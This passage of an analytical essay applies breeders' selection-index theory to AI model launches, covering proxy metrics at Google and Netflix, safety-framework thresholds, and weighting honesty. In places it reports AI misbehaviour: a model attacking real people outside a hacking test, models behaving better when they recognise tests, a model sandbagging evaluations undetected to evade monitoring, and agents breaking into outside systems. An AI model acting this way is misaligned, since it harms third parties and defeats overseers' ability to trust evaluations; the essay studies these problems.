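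Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skill, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

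Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they were better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

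A selection index treats behaviour in tests and behaviour in use as two correlated traits, like egg-laying in single and shared cages. If every candidate behaves better in tests by the same amount, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. The ranking can be wrong when that amount differs between candidates, and 27 points for Fable 5.2 against 4 for Fable 5.1 is a large difference.

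Suppose the correlation between the two traits is 0.5. A candour test with a reliability of 0.8 would then have a squared correlation of only 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 with candour in use, the same figure as the reliability of the expert testers' vague impressions in the invented version of the GPT-4o decision. If approval and candour were valued equally, the formal test would get the same small coefficient as those impressions, and the update would launch.

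Test recognition can also distort the covariances. If more capable candidates are better at spotting tests and behave better when they do, capability and safety scores will rise together even if capability and safety in use don't. The developer would then enter a favourable covariance in its tables when the true one might be zero or unfavourable.

To learn whether test results carry over to real use, the developer has to compare them with samples of that use. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, sycophancy fell by about as much in samples of answers to users as it did on the test. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and models have since become better at recognizing tests.

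## Launch metrics at Google and Netflix computed as a selection index

Online services also have trouble linking test results to the outcomes they want. A streaming company wants its subscribers to stay, but most changes to a menu or a recommendation algorithm affect retention too little for an ordinary A/B test to detect. Experimenters call the outcome they care about the north star metric. When that metric responds too slowly or is too noisy, they judge a change by a proxy metric, such as clicks, that responds faster or more clearly.

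Statisticians at Google and Netflix have worked out how to use records of past tests to weight launch metrics. Their equation is nearly the same as Smith and Hazel's.

### The best proxy at Google

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) treats a company's A/B tests as draws from one population. Each product change has an unobserved true effect on every metric. The company sees an estimated effect, which is the true effect plus noise from the random assignment of users to groups. This is the breeders' model y = g + e, with a product change in place of an animal.

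A good proxy is one whose estimated effect follows the true effect on the north star. For a single proxy, the correlation between the two is

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. This equals r multiplied by the square root of the proxy's reliability, the same product that appears in the breeders' formula for a correlated response.

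With several proxies, Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the correlation between the weighted sum and the true north star effect. A selection index does the same when the breeding goal is a trait that breeders can't measure on the candidates. They find the weights with a method from finance for choosing the portfolio of shares with the highest return for its risk. Two proxies that carry the same information shouldn't both get a large weight, just as an investor shouldn't put a lot of money into each of two shares that rise and fall together.

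They tested the method on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, each with roughly one million to one hundred million users. Experts picked three short-term metrics. The researchers fitted the weights on three-quarters of the tests and scored them on the remaining quarter, then repeated this with a different quarter held out until every test had been used for scoring. They compared the method with an older one from *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (Richardson, Zito and colleagues, 2023), which looks for the best compromise between sensitivity and agreement with the north star but uses the same weights for every test.

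| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older composite | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Short-term metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Short-term metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Short-term metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the metric changed significantly. To calculate agreement, the researchers counted the tests in which the metric and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracted those in which they moved in opposite directions, and divided the result by the number of tests in which the north star moved significantly.

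The new composite did best on agreement and quality, but its quality is still low. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.302 means that the composite gets the direction of the true long-term effect right 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the older composite. A company that runs thousands of tests may still want that improvement, but it would make little difference to a single launch decision.

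### Separating true effects from noise

To compute the weights, a company needs the covariances of the true effects. Breeders use family records to estimate G, while experimenters can rely on the size of their tests. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, start from the fact that, across many tests,

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

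The noise depends on how much individual users differ, which a company can measure precisely on its whole user base. Subtracting the noise covariance from the covariance of the measured effects leaves the covariance of the true effects. The method assumes that the noise has the same structure in every test.

Without this correction, a company can even get the sign of the correlation wrong. People who click a lot also tend to buy a lot, so a test group that happens to contain more of them will score higher on both metrics. But making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. The estimated effects may then be positively correlated across tests when the true effects are negatively correlated, just as the correlation a farmer observes between two traits can differ in sign from the genetic correlation. In a simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects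 have a correlation of 0.2 and the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the estimated effects have a correlation of 0.53.

Bibaut and colleagues examined 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each test to one million users, the slope between short-term and long-term effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise removed about 63% of the error in the covariance, although they measured that error against the corrected figure from the full-sized tests.

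A company can also split the users of each test into two random halves and compare the effect on one metric in the first half with the effect on the other in the second. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels out on average, as when a developer runs the same evaluation twice.

Noise also makes past launches look better than they were, because a change sometimes wins by luck. Experimenters call this the winner's curse. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid it by picking the winner with some of the users and measuring its gain on the rest. Using this method on 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new launch rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by 33%. The evidence was only moderately strong, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but Netflix adopted the rule.

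### The same equation as Smith and Hazel's

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the north star is unavailable when the company has to decide. Often it is available but very noisy, and the company has to combine it with the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives the weights for this case. The company launches a change if the weighted sum of its estimated effects is more than z standard errors above zero, and Chou looks for the weights that bring the largest expected gain in the north star. For large enough tests, they are approximately proportional to

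(Σ + (1 + z²) 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here n is the number of users in each of two groups, Σ is the covariance table of the true effects, and Ω is the covariance table of individual users' results. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the north star.

The breeders' formula is b = P⁻¹Gw, and each part of it has a counterpart here:

- The measurements y are the estimated effects on the proxy and the north star.
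- G is Σ, because both describe how the true values vary together.
- P is Σ + 2Ω/n, the true variation plus the noise. Each group contributes noise of Ω/n, and there are two groups.
- The economic weights w are (0, 1), because the company values only the north star.
- Gw is therefore the second column of Σ, which is Γ.

Substituting these into the breeders' formula gives b = (Σ + 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ. Chou's formula gives the same expression when z = 0, because 1 + z² becomes 1. So when a company launches every change with a positive score, Chou's weights are the Smith-Hazel index with all the economic weight on the north star.

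The expected gain also matches the breeders' response formula. At z = 0, Chou's formula for the gain per test is 0.399 × b′Γ/√(b′Pb), and the breeders' formula has the selection intensity i in place of 0.399. Keeping the better half of the candidates gives i = 0.798, and half of all tests lead to a launch, so the average over all tests is half of 0.798, or 0.399.

Neither Chou nor Tripuraneni and colleagues cite any work on breeding. Chou describes the formula as a penalised regression, so the two fields probably derived it independently.

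Breeders rank candidates and keep the best without testing whether each one is significantly better than average, so they don't compute the z that both papers use. They also allow negative coefficients, whereas both papers restrict the weights to zero or more.

### Why small tests favour the sensitive metric

Chou's simulation uses these values, with the proxy listed first and the north star second:

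Σ = [1, 0.08; 0.08, 0.01], Ω = [25, 8; 8, 16], z = 1.645

The true effects have a correlation of 0.8, and z = 1.645 is the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided test. With 1,000 users per group, the calculation runs as follows:

- noise table, 2Ω/n: [0.05, 0.016; 0.016, 0.032]
- multiplied by 1 + 1.645² = 3.706: [0.185, 0.059; 0.059, 0.119]
- added to Σ: [1.185, 0.139; 0.139, 0.129]
- proxy: 0.1286 × 0.08 − 0.1393 × 0.01 = 0.0089
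- north star: 1.1853 × 0.01 − 0.1393 × 0.08 = 0.0007

(The last two lines leave out the determinant of the table, which divides both numbers and so doesn't affect their ratio.) The proxy gets 93% of the weight. Larger tests give a very different result:

| Users per group | Reliability, proxy | Reliability, north star | Proxy's weight, z = 1.645 | Proxy's weight, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 93% | 46% |
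| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 37% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 11% | 3% |

The company cares only about the north star in every row. But in a small test, most of the variation in the estimated effect on the north star is noise. With 1,000 users per group, the estimated effect on the proxy has a correlation of 0.78 with the true effect on the north star, while the estimated effect on the north star has a correlation of only 0.49. With 20,000 users per group, the correlations are 0.80 and 0.93. Adding users makes the north star estimate much more informative, but the proxy's correlation can't exceed 0.80, which is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics.

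The threshold shifts the weights further towards the proxy. A noisy score rarely exceeds a threshold set in standard errors, so the company misses good changes unless the score is precise. If the company launched every change with a positive score, the north star alone would be a better guide than the proxy alone from about 5,500 users per group. With the threshold, this crossover rises to about 23,000 users per group.

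These percentages understate the proxy's influence because they apply to effects measured in raw units, and true effects on the north star vary only a tenth as much as those on the proxy. If we use standard deviations of the estimated effects as the units instead, the proxy's 11% at 20,000 users becomes 54%.

Relying on the proxy alone also leads to more mistaken launches as the test gets larger. In this simulation, a change with no true effect on the north star would launch 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. A larger test more reliably detects effects on clicks, including those that don't change the north star.

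### Clicks and plays at Netflix

Chou applied the formula to 15 A/B tests at Netflix with 50 treatment arms (versions under test). The north star metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. Clicks were six times as sensitive as plays by Chou's measure, which compares the spread of effects with their standard error.

The best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight at the median test size of about five million users per arm, and all of it below about two million. At 25 million, it gave plays about 90%. In the simulation, the proxy would get all the weight below about 800 users, because the formula then gives the north star a negative coefficient. The two metrics share so much noise that the north star's estimate is more useful for correcting the proxy than as evidence on its own.

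The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size. This is weaker evidence than the Google evaluation because Chou calculated the returns from covariances estimated on the same 15 tests and chose the weights to maximise those returns. Fixing the weights first and then applying them to later tests would be a fairer trial.

Chou lists other limits. The derivation assumes that true effects are normally distributed, although the main conclusions held in simulations with more extreme effects. It also assumes that tests are independent draws from one population, and the method requires records of past experiments.

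### Estimating the tables from model launches

An AI developer could estimate G from its own past launches and trials in the same way. The closest published example is Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), which used earlier A/B tests of a chat assistant to learn how scores calculated before a test predict its effect on engagement. The tests compared training checkpoints and system prompts. The score came from a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. A weighted sum combined it with three other features, including whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the version it would replace.

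Li and colleagues fixed the weights and then tested them on eight later experiments. In 35 comparisons between tiers, the classifier alone predicted the right direction once and the wrong direction 31 times. The weighted sum predicted the right direction 33 times and never the wrong one. But in the 78 comparisons within a tier, the weighted sum correctly identified 25 of the 33 significant effects and the classifier alone identified 23, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues say that choosing among checkpoints and prompts mostly involves comparisons within a tier. Knowing how tiers differ doesn't help much with the choice a launch panel usually faces.

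There are also few comparable launches. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.06 with 307 independent tests, 0.14 with 50, and 0.5 with five, the number of major updates to GPT-4o. Trials of prompts and checkpoints would add data, but a new base model may not have the same covariances.

Users of a chatbot also change what they ask when the model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that write emails. The better one does at least as well on routine and difficult requests, but its excellent first answers encourage users to try harder tasks. In the second round it succeeds 72% of the time and the weaker model 83%. An A/B test that counted successful answers would favour the weaker model, while a test that gave both models the same questions would favour the better one. If the north star metric is a success rate, the developer should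 also record which tasks users attempted.

### What one business outcome leaves out

In Chou's formula, setting w = (0, 1) means valuing a change only by how much it adds to the north star metric. That may be acceptable for a menu, but for an AI model the metric would have to represent honesty and safety as well as revenue, and engagement clearly doesn't. Li and colleagues warn that a user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and they advise against using their score as a launch criterion.

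A selection index can assign value to more than one metric. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a rule for Amazon's supply chain experiments. The rule combines each test with past ones to predict the true effect on every metric, multiplies each prediction by a stated trade-off, and compares the total with the costs. If effects are normally distributed and average zero, the predictions are the breeders' GP⁻¹y, and the total is a full selection index.

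Someone still has to choose the trade-offs. In one Amazon test, the decision depended on how much the company would invest for a given improvement in customer experience, whose value was unknown. Ng and Imbens consider inferring the weights from past launches, but a single set of weights may not fit them all, and the method would repeat old mistakes. They also consider predicting how much revenue a better customer experience brings. This would count customers' interests only as far as they affect revenue, much as Net Merit counts a cow's udder infection only by what it costs the farmer.

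Chou's procedure can remove a metric that would warn of harm. Suppose a developer adds a candour score to the blend, and changes that raise retention tend to lower candour. The formula may then give candour a negative coefficient, as the breeder's index did with leg health when the breeder placed no value on it. Chou's procedure drops any metric with a negative coefficient, so it would drop candour for conflicting with the business goal.

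The size of the test affects how much candour the developer loses. Suppose true candour has an invented correlation of −0.3 with the proxy in Chou's simulation and none with the north star. At the 5% threshold, the average launched change lowers candour by 0.30 standard deviations with 1,000 users per group and by 0.18 with 20,000, because the proxy gets less weight in the larger test. Chou advises companies with good proxies to run more and smaller tests, which makes sense for the north star but would increase the hidden loss of candour per launch.

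To prevent the loss, the developer has to assign candour its own value and measure it well, because an index gives less weight to a warning from a noisy test. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes limiting launches by the expected loss on the worst metric, or by a weighted sum of expected losses across metrics. A noisy test then raises the expected loss, rather than weakening the warning, and blocks the launch until the team collects more data. Under either rule, the vague unease of OpenAI's expert testers would have been a reason to run a better test before releasing the GPT-4o update.

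## Minimum safety levels in release frameworks

A selection index lets a developer offset a loss on one trait with a gain on another. For a few very dangerous capabilities, AI companies have published frameworks meant to limit that trade. Each framework defines capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

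Breeders call this form of selection independent culling levels. The breeder sets a minimum for each trait and rejects every candidate that falls below any minimum, however good its other traits are.

### The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model is High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. An internal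 Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

The minimum therefore applies to the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI can add filters, monitoring or limits on access until the combination passes.

OpenAI first used the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Separately, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into another organisation's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026),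 the company restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, although Astra launched within four weeks of the first warning. In 2025, OpenAI had said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. By August 2026 it had not made the update, and some Astra training continued under stricter controls. This wasn't clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But the framework contains no standard for Critical models that outsiders could use to check the release.

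Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. If a model reaches one of these levels, Google releases it only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant but less severe harm.

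Until February 2026, the strictest form of Anthropic's rule committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment but didn't lower any existing safeguards.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed, and the company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that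 catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic doesn't yet match them.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Critics reply that a commitment is worth little if a company drops it under competitive pressure. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken its word. In selection theory terms, Anthropic has moved from a culling level towards an index, because a large enough benefit can now outweigh a risk.

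OpenAI and Google also take competitors' models into account. OpenAI may relax a requirement if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Google considers which similar models are already available when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

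### Traits with and without a threshold

| Trait | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or evasion of control by the model itself | Under research | Yes | Tracked level |
| Manipulating people | No | No | Exploratory |
| Sycophancy and everyday honesty | No | No | No |

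A "no" means only that the framework has no threshold for the trait. The companies test for many other harms, and after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because persuasion didn't meet these criteria. The criteria would also have excluded the broilers' weak legs and the cows' lower fertility, which developed gradually and which breeders could at least partly reverse.

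The rules for retesting have a similar gap. Google fully reassesses a later version of a model only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for safety. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Neither rule would trigger a new assessment of an update that is no more capable but much less candid.

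### Why an index usually gains more

Hazel and Lush (1942), in *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection*, compared independent culling levels, a selection index, and selection for one trait at a time. They found that the index produces the most gain and selection for one trait at a time produces the least.

Suppose a breeder wants to improve n uncorrelated traits that are equally valuable and have the same heritability, h², all measured in standard deviations. Selecting on one trait at intensity i improves it by i × h² and leaves the others unchanged, so total merit rises by i × h². The best index is the sum of all n scores, which has a standard deviation of √n. Parents chosen on this index at the same intensity are i√n above average in total, so merit rises by √n × i × h². Each trait improves more slowly than if it were selected alone, but all of them improve at once.

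With culling levels, the breeder has to be more lenient on each trait to keep the same number of animals. To keep 5% of candidates using two equal minimums, the breeder must pass 22.4% on each trait, because 0.224 × 0.224 = 0.05. Keeping the top 22.4% gives an intensity of 1.34 per trait, or 2.67 in total. The table gives the total superiority of the chosen 5%, adding up the standard deviations for all traits:

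| Number of traits | One at a time | Culling levels | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.67 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 3.37 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 4.37 | 6.52 |

Culling achieves 92% of the index's gain with two traits but only 67% with ten. It loses gain because it ignores how far a candidate is from each minimum. It rejects an animal that is outstanding on nine traits and just below the minimum on the tenth, but keeps one that barely passes all ten. This happens more often as the number of traits increases.

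### When a surplus can't pay for a deficit

This ranking holds if total merit is a weighted sum, so that enough extra growth can always make up for worse legs. A weighted sum describes severe harm poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step down a safety scale multiplies the expected number of catastrophes by ten, and that one catastrophe cancels out the value of 100 units of capability.

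| Steps below the current model | Expected catastrophes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |

A developer who estimates the safety weight from the first step will subtract 0.9 units for each step of safety lost. A candidate with five more units of capability and three fewer steps of safety then scores 2.3 points higher on the index (5 − 2.7), although its true merit is about 95 units lower.

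If the safety test leaves a candidate's true position uncertain, with a standard deviation of one step, the expected cost is about 14 times the cost at the best estimate, because being one step worse than expected adds far more cost than being one step better saves. A developer with a noisy test should therefore set a higher minimum.

Goddard (1983), in *Selection Indices for Non-Linear Profit Functions*, showed that a linear index can still be best when profit is a curved function of the herd's average for each trait. The most profitable averages are at the edge of what selection can reach, and a linear index with suitable weights leads there. The breeder has to choose the weights for the herd as it will be after selection, and update them as the herd changes.

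Goddard's argument relies on averaging over many animals, whereas a developer ships one model and bears the full loss from that model's position on the curve. A linear index still works if the candidates are so similar that the curve between them is nearly straight. In the invented example, a weight based on the slope at the current model gives an error of only about 11% in the loss from a tenth of a step. The curve may well be nearly straight across small differences in tone or helpfulness, but it probably isn't across differences in how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

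With a minimum, the developer also doesn't have to assign a value to a catastrophe, and can set the limit before seeing the other results, when it is less tempted to excuse a bad score. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The description is fair, since a binding rule helps a company resist temptation but also prevents it from adapting if the rule turns out to be wrong.

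### Decline above the minimum

Under a culling level, a candidate that passes gains no advantage from being any safer. If 95% of candidates pass, those that pass average only 0.11 standard deviations above the mean on that trait. Selection for something else can then lower the trait towards the minimum. In the earlier example of choosing among five candidates by user preference, honesty fell by 0.28 standard deviations per launch. If the average candidate starts two standard deviations above a minimum for honesty, and every loss carries over to the next batch, only about one candidate in eight would fail the minimum after three launches. After about seven, the average candidate would be at the minimum.

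A trait without a minimum can decline without limit, and its decline can undermine the minimum set for another trait. One of Astra's safeguards monitors its written reasoning, which had become less revealing than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI relied on monitoring to meet one minimum but had published no minimum for how easily the model could be monitored.

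A company can also change the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research so that it no longer counts as crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. That may be a good reason for the change, but revising a threshold as models get closer to it makes it a weaker constraint.

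### Passing on a retry

A test result includes some noise, so an unsafe candidate can pass by luck. Suppose a candidate's true safety is one standard deviation of the noise below the minimum. It passes whenever the noise adds more than one standard deviation to its score, which happens 16% of the time. If a developer tests five such candidates independently, the probability that at least one passes is

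1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The same calculation applies to a single candidate that takes five independent tests, if the developer counts only the best result. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that keeps making small changes and retesting after each failure will eventually pass, even if none of the changes help.

The developer can prevent this by running the test five times on one candidate and averaging the scores, which shrinks the noise by a factor of √5 and lowers the candidate's chance of passing to 1.3%. For five different candidates, the developer could instead raise the minimum by 0.83 standard deviations of the noise, which reduces the chance that any of them passes to 16%. But a candidate that is truly one standard deviation above the original minimum would then pass only 57% of the time instead of 84%, so making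 the test more precise is better than raising the minimum.

Another remedy is to use several different tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes checks during research, internal use and public release. If all three stages tested for the same fault and their errors were independent, the unsafe candidate would pass all three only 0.4% of the time. In practice the stages are designed to find different problems, and a model that can detect when it is being tested could pass all of them for that reason.

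A second attempt can succeed through real improvement rather than luck. OpenAI changed Astra's safeguards and tested them with both new and old attacks. When OpenAI tested whether models could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can also retry. If their attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 36% of the time, which is one reason OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals.

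In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets outside the assignment. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its announcement. Even 100 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%.

These calculations assume a numerical minimum, but the frameworks mostly rely on judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. If the standard is vague, outsiders can't tell whether a candidate passed because it improved or because the judges became more lenient.

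### Minimums first, then an index

A developer can combine the two methods by rejecting every candidate that fails a minimum for severe harm and ranking the rest on an index. Aviagen did much the same with its broilers when it discarded birds with visible leg defects and used an index that included leg health. Traits with a minimum should also have a positive weight in the index, so that a candidate gets credit for being safer than the minimum.

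The combined rule reduces the gain on the other traits somewhat. If two of five candidates fail the minimum, the developer chooses the best of three, and the selection intensity falls from 1.16 to 0.85. That reduces the expected gain by about 27% if the index isn't correlated with the trait that has the minimum. A loss of this size is much easier to justify for avoiding a catastrophe than for avoiding a slightly irritating tone.

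Adding more minimums also causes more false alarms. If a developer has ten independent minimums and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound candidates, a sound candidate will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Staff who see sound candidates fail this often will be tempted to retry or overrule the tests, including the ones that matter most. The developer should therefore reserve minimums for harms that are severe or hard to reverse, and test for those harms as precisely as possible.

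Sycophancy is a borderline case. A developer can withdraw a flattering model within days, which is an argument for giving candour a weight rather than a minimum. But some of the harm to users is irreversible, so answers to people in a mental health crisis should have a separate minimum. A minimum also has the practical advantage that staff must run a test to apply it, whereas they can leave an unmeasured trait out of an index and may not notice.

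If every candidate falls below the minimum safety level, a developer using only an index would still release the highest-scoring one, while a developer using the minimum would keep the old model. The old model may be faulty too, like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025, so the developer should also test it against the minimum.

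## Weighting rules compared on one launch decision

Suppose a developer has ten finished candidates, scores each on capability, user preference and honesty, and can ship one. Selection index theory predicts how each way of combining the scores affects all three qualities. The numbers in this example are invented.

The true qualities each have a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. Capability and preference have a correlation of 0.3, capability and honesty have none, and preference and honesty have a correlation of −0.5. (The sign of the last one follows the experiments on training for approval.) Noise adds a variance of 0.25 to the capability and preference scores and 1 to the honesty score, so the reliabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. In the order capability, preference, honesty,

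P = [1.25, 0.3, 0; 0.3, 1.25, −0.5; 0, −0.5, 2]

G = [1, 0.3, 0; 0.3, 1, −0.5; 0, −0.5, 1]

The table gives the expected difference between the shipped model and the average candidate, in the same order. Choosing the best of ten candidates gives a selection intensity of 1.54, so the last column is 1.54 times the middle one, except for the minimum, which selects in two steps.

| Rule | Per unit of intensity | Best of ten |
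|---|---|---|
| Ignore honesty | +0.74, +0.74, −0.28 | +1.14, +1.14, −0.44 |
| Equal economic weights | +0.79, +0.48, +0.08 | +1.22, +0.74, +0.12 |
| Restricted index, honesty level | +0.80, +0.55, 0 | +1.23, +0.84, 0 |
| Desired gains, capability and preference equal, honesty level | +0.64, +0.64, 0 | +0.99, +0.99, 0 |
| Minimum at average measured honesty, then highest capability plus preference | – | about +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 |

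A developer who ignores honesty adds the other two scores. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1.25 + 1.25 + 2 × 0.3) = 1.76 and a covariance of −0.5 with honesty, so honesty falls by 0.5 / 1.76 = 0.28. With equal economic weights, the coefficients are 0.90, 0.58 and 0.40, and honesty rises slightly. In the flock selected for growth, where the leg score had a heritability of only 0.1, equal weights made leg health worse.

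The minimum raises honesty the most of the five rules, but an index can raise it as much with less loss in the other qualities. If honesty has an economic weight of 1.4, the best of ten candidates is expected to gain about 1.2 in capability, 0.5 in preference and 0.4 in honesty. These gains match or exceed those from the minimum on every quality. The case for a minimum is stronger for severe harms than for an ordinary difference in honesty.

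### Holding honesty level

Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog worked out how to improve some traits while holding others still in *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959). They kept Smith and Hazel's aim of making the index follow true merit as closely as possible, and added the condition that the restricted trait must have no covariance with the index. For honesty, the condition is the third row of G multiplied by the coefficients:

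0 × b(capability) − 0.5 × b(preference) + 1 × b(honesty) = 0

The coefficient for honesty must therefore be half the coefficient for preference. Many sets of coefficients satisfy this, and the restricted index is the one that raises merit most. A developer can find it by starting from economic weights of 1, 1 and 0 and raising the weight on honesty until the predicted change is zero:

- With no weight on honesty, the covariance between honesty and the index is −0.455.
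- Each unit of weight on honesty adds 0.559 to that covariance.
- The covariance reaches zero at a weight of 0.455 / 0.559 = 0.81.
- The coefficients at that weight are 0.89, 0.63 and 0.31.

If the developer holds honesty constant, the combined gain in capability and preference is 1.35 per unit of selection intensity, compared with 1.48 if the developer ignores honesty. The constraint reduces the gain by 9%.

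Honesty stays level only on average over many launches. In any single launch, the shipped model has a 50% chance of being less honest than the average candidate and a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation below it. With the minimum, the chance of being below average is about a third, because the developer first rejects the candidates that score worst on honesty.

A restricted index also prevents the restricted trait from improving. If the developer values all three qualities equally, the ordinary index raises honesty by 0.08, and restricting honesty would eliminate that gain. A launch panel should therefore restrict a trait only when the ordinary index predicts an unacceptable fall in it.

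### Choosing the gains directly

John Pesek and R. J. Baker went further in *Desired Improvement in Relation to Selection Indices* (1969). In their method, breeders state how much they want each trait to change relative to the others, and don't need economic weights at all. If d lists the desired changes, and the breeder measures the same traits that appear in d, the coefficients are

b = G⁻¹d

Suppose the panel wants capability and preference to rise equally while honesty stays unchanged, so that d = (1, 1, 0). The coefficients are then 0.68, 1.06 and 0.53, and the index has a standard deviation of 1.56. Capability and preference each gain 1 / 1.56 = 0.64 per unit of selection intensity. The panel chooses the proportions of the gains, but their size depends on the selection intensity and on how well the tests work.

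Plant breeders still use the method. A 2023 manual from Excellence in Breeding explains it step by step and includes software for adjusting the list of desired gains. The method appeals to breeders because economic values take a lot of work to estimate and change with the market.

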